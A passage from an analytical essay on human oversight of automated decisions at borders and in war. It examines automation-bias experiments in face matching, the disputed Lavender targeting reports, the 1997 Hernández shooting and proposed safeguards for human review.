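Both groups also failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45 percent of trials, which the study calls *algorithm aversion*. The figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to count people who had agreed with the AI from the start and so had nothing to change. The number of trials is about what the design would produce with those people included.

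Face matching is closer to everyday border work. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, half of which were of the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

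| Viewing time | Final accuracy with the system's help | Relative fall in accuracy after a wrong system answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 31% |

Overall, the system's help raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but participants would have scored 92.3 percent by copying all of its answers. They accepted some of the system's errors and overruled many of its correct answers. They were most easily misled when unsure. Those who had been guessing switched to a wrong system answer in 33 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for those who had felt certain. The smaller fall after ten seconds may be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

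Telling people more about face-matching software doesn't seem to protect them from its errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three face-matching experiments with 94, 78 and 75 participants, using software that was right about 93 percent of the time. In the first, the researchers described the same software as 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy. The description made no clear difference to people's performance. When the software was wrong, people did worse than they did without help.

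In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues also displayed the software's similarity score. The score helped slightly when the software was right but didn't help people catch its errors. An officer who sees "87 percent similar" beside a false match may find the match more convincing.

People also lean towards answers from other people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. An earlier decision about the faces influenced the ratings equally whether the volunteers thought it came from a computer or a human. A supervisor who reads a subordinate's conclusion first is influenced in much the same way.

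People lean towards a machine's answer once they have seen it, especially when they are unsure, but they also reject many answers, often correct ones. The premise that people tend to approve a machine's answer is therefore imprecise.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review in a lethal setting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army allegedly used to pick out suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they had. Its list at one point reached 37,000 people, though the army knew it was only 90 percent accurate.

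According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check could catch only errors that had put a woman on the list. If the 90 percent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

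One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,300 hours, a month's work for 75 officers. An army at war could probably have found that many. So if the account is right, the reviews were short because somebody decided that longer ones weren't worth the staff or the delay, not because the list was too long.

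The Israeli army disputes the account. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". The army also said that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

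Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the evidence pointed to AI tools serving speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This problem is separate from hurried review, because bad data can mislead even an officer who takes time.

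Kahn and colleagues think the report of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Human control failed at the review if officers approved names without looking, but if commanders knowingly accepted a high risk of error, people were in control and used that control badly. In that case, a loss of human control doesn't explain the deaths. Both could be true, since a lenient threshold produces a longer list, which leaves less time for each name.

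### What leaders see and what rules stop

Leaders tend to see a system's output but few of its errors. CBP's tower programme met its detection target, but the agency has never audited the deaths near its towers. In the Iran war, US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time, far more than a senior commander could examine one by one. Such a commander has to rely on summaries, which seldom include the share of targets that were mistakes, because nobody knows it yet.

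Software can record everything it does, which no patrol can. If an agency kept every alert, image and reviewer's response, its director could know more about a thousand decisions than earlier commanders knew about ten. If leaders don't know how these decisions are made, that is largely because they have chosen not to keep the records. CBP, for example, could keep its tower footage for longer.

Even with better records, leaders could remove human reviewers where they are still needed. An agency that ran Hua and colleagues' experiment on its own staff would find that the software's results were better without the reviewers, and might reasonably remove them. That could be the right decision at an airport gate, provided a refused traveller can reach an officer at a desk. But for a watchlist stop or a decision to shoot, the reviewer may be the last chance to prevent a serious mistake, and a total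 error count gives that mistake the same weight as a traveller's two-minute delay.

Besides the exemptions and postponed deadlines in current law, another problem is that agencies tend to assess each system separately. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* reports that DHS policy does not treat detection towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI, because they only detect. That may be fair for a single tower. But if CBP connects the tower to a drone that launches itself, and later to a face search, each part could pass its own assessment without anyone assessing how the combined system affects a person.

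Rules have sometimes reversed a change, though. After a Marine shot Esequiel Hernández in 1997, the Defense Department suspended all ground reconnaissance missions in support of domestic police. According to The Intercept's *When Soldiers Patrol the Border, Civilians Get Killed* (2018), a new policy then required the defence secretary or deputy secretary to approve any use of ground troops at the border. Active-duty troops are now back in the Big Bend region, where Hernández died, for the first time in 30 years. But the approval rule was still useful because it made a senior official responsible for sending troops, so they could not be sent by default.

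### The case for automating more

People who think the worry is overblown point out that detecting someone and shooting them are separate acts. A state can automate all detection and still forbid automating any later step. The autonomous towers on the Mexican border, for example, have no guns. Towers may even make the border safer for residents, because they do a job that armed soldiers would otherwise do.

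The Hernández shooting is a strong example. *A Death on the Border* (Lukeman, 1998), a US National War College case study, describes four camouflaged Marines under a 22-year-old corporal, Clemente Banuelos. They were on their first mission of this kind, hiding by day and watching a river crossing for smugglers by night. Shortly after six on the evening of 20 May 1997, Hernández was herding his goats near Redford, Texas, with the old .22 rifle he carried against wild animals. He fired twice at some bushes about 200 yards away, in the direction of the Marines, who radioed that they were taking fire.

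Higher-ranking Marines in an operations centre gave Banuelos permission to return fire if threatened again. His team then moved parallel to Hernández to keep him in view, although their rules prohibited pursuit. At 6:27 Banuelos fired one shot, which killed Hernández. Banuelos said Hernández had raised his rifle towards another Marine.

Investigators disagreed about the Marines' account of the shooting. The Marine Corps' inquiry found the shooting justified but blamed commanders for poor training. The Intercept points out that Hernández was right-handed and that the bullet entered his right side, which suggests he wasn't aiming at the Marines. A congressional report found "serious doubts" about that account, according to The Seattle Times. Two Texas grand juries declined to indict Banuelos. *Inquiry Into Goatherd's Slaying Ends*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Justice Department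 had closed its civil-rights investigation. The government paid the family about $1 million without admitting fault.

By the four-part test, the Marines had authority, the power not to fire and at least a few minutes to think, but they lacked information. The sociologist Timothy Dunn told The Intercept that the Border Patrol had falsely claimed that about 80 percent of the villagers were involved in drug trafficking. According to The Austin Chronicle, the congressional report found that nobody had told the Marines that innocent people there often carry guns. Hernández almost certainly didn't know the Marines were there.

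An autonomous surveillance tower now stands a few miles from the highway sign that commemorates him. If a tower had been there instead of the Marines, an agent watching its video from an office would not have felt under attack and would have had no reason to shoot. The tower would also have recorded what happened, which Lukeman thought would never be fully known. This supports automating detection, but only if it keeps armed people away. The Army crews who used their gunsights to search for people on the same border had better cameras than the Marines but were doing the same job.

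Machines are also more consistent than people, who sometimes overrule them disastrously. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Slow approval can also get defenders killed. How much this matters depends on how many of the flying objects are attack drones and how many are aircraft carrying people. Suppose software marks 100 objects as hostile, and waiting for a person's approval lets one in 20 attack drones get through, each killing one defender. Suppose also that the reviewer recognises half of the aircraft carrying people.

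| | In a war | On a quiet border |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | 98 | 2 |
| Aircraft carrying two people each | 2 | 10 |
| Balloons and other harmless objects | 0 | 88 |
| Defenders' lives lost through the delay | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Lives the reviewer saves | 2 | 10 |

With these invented numbers, automatic fire reduces deaths in the war but increases them on the quiet border, even with the same weapon and reviewer. The danger is that an army buys the system for the war and leaves the setting unchanged in peacetime. Even in war, firing quickly can kill the wrong people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after the automated tracking and identification in Patriot air-defence systems failed. An established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to the accidents.

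The argument that human control will last is persuasive for guns aimed at people, because a government has to take a visible step to let one fire by itself. It is much weaker for decisions that need no weapon. A gate that stays shut or a watchlist alert that officers always obey can become automatic in practice without any new equipment. Human control seems more likely to fade first in these decisions, which attract less attention and often harm people who are already on the other side of the border.

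### Safeguards for human review

Each of the usual proposals restores some of what a person needs in order to decide otherwise, and none restores all of it.

| Safeguard | Information | Time | Authority | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review quota | No | Yes | No | No |
| Planted test cases | Yes, about the reviewers | No | No | No |
| Logs | Yes, afterwards | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes, for leaders and perhaps the public | No | Only if leaders must act on it | Only if auditors can suspend the system |
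| Limits by zone and target type | No | Yes, because people decide beforehand | Yes, for whoever sets the limits | Yes, outside the limits |

A *review quota* caps how many cases one person may approve in an hour. It would rule out 20-second reviews of people on a target list, and that alone justifies having one. But in Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the faces for ten seconds instead of two were only about two percentage points more accurate. Extra time helps most if the reviewer can use it to learn something new, by questioning the traveller or opening the intelligence file.

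Reviewers should also record their own answer before they see the machine's. This isn't enough, since participants in Hua and colleagues' study did so and still often changed a correct answer. An agency could lock the first answer and send disagreements to a second person who sees neither answer. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. The EU's requirement that two people separately confirm a face match will help only if the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's answer.

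The choice of reviewer also matters. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that a relatively skilled group did better with the software's help than either they or the software did alone, but the average person did not. Border agencies could test for this ability before giving anyone the job.

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers really check for errors is to use *planted test cases*, which are known errors that an agency slips into their normal work. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If officers at a crossing miss 10 of 50 planted false matches, their estimated miss rate is 20 percent, give or take 11 percentage points.

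Planted test cases may also keep reviewers alert to rare errors. When Kokje and colleagues made mismatched faces rare, people became more likely to call any pair a match, though their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can help people with rare mismatches but can also bias them. Planting tests is dangerous when the operator controls a weapon, because an operator who suspects that a target is only a test may fire more readily. The army would have to lock the gun during tests and make sure the operator knows it is locked.

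Logs should record what the software showed, how long the reviewer looked, whether they opened the underlying file and what they decided. Within a day, such logs can show that reviewers habitually spend only 20 seconds on a case. But the rate at which reviewers agree with the software is hard to interpret on its own. The Washington Times (2024) quotes an Israeli army web page that described the goal of an AI targeting tool as "a complete match" between its recommendation and a person's identification. A perfect match could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and finding out which requires cases with a known answer.

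Independent audits would help settle disputes like the one over Lavender, where outsiders have had to choose between the accounts of anonymous officers and an official denial. Auditors need access to the raw alerts, including those that led to no action, and to the cases the system missed. They also need some way to get their findings acted on. GAO has criticised CBP's surveillance programmes for years, but the agency has kept buying towers because GAO reports to Congress and can't shut down a programme itself.

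*Limits by zone and target type* depend least on anyone staying alert. A state could allow automatic fire only at drones and missiles, only around a military base and only during an attack, and build the weapon so that it can't fire automatically at a person. It could also forbid any system to turn someone away unless an officer with the power to admit them has seen them. These limits still hold when the operator is tired or the radio link is down, but leaders can loosen them after each emergency until they rule out very little.

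Permission for each automated step could lapse after, say, six months unless a named minister renewed it with the latest test results and error rates attached. A step would then no longer continue merely because nobody had looked at it, and anyone harmed by it would know who had decided to keep it. The minister might still sign without reading the results.
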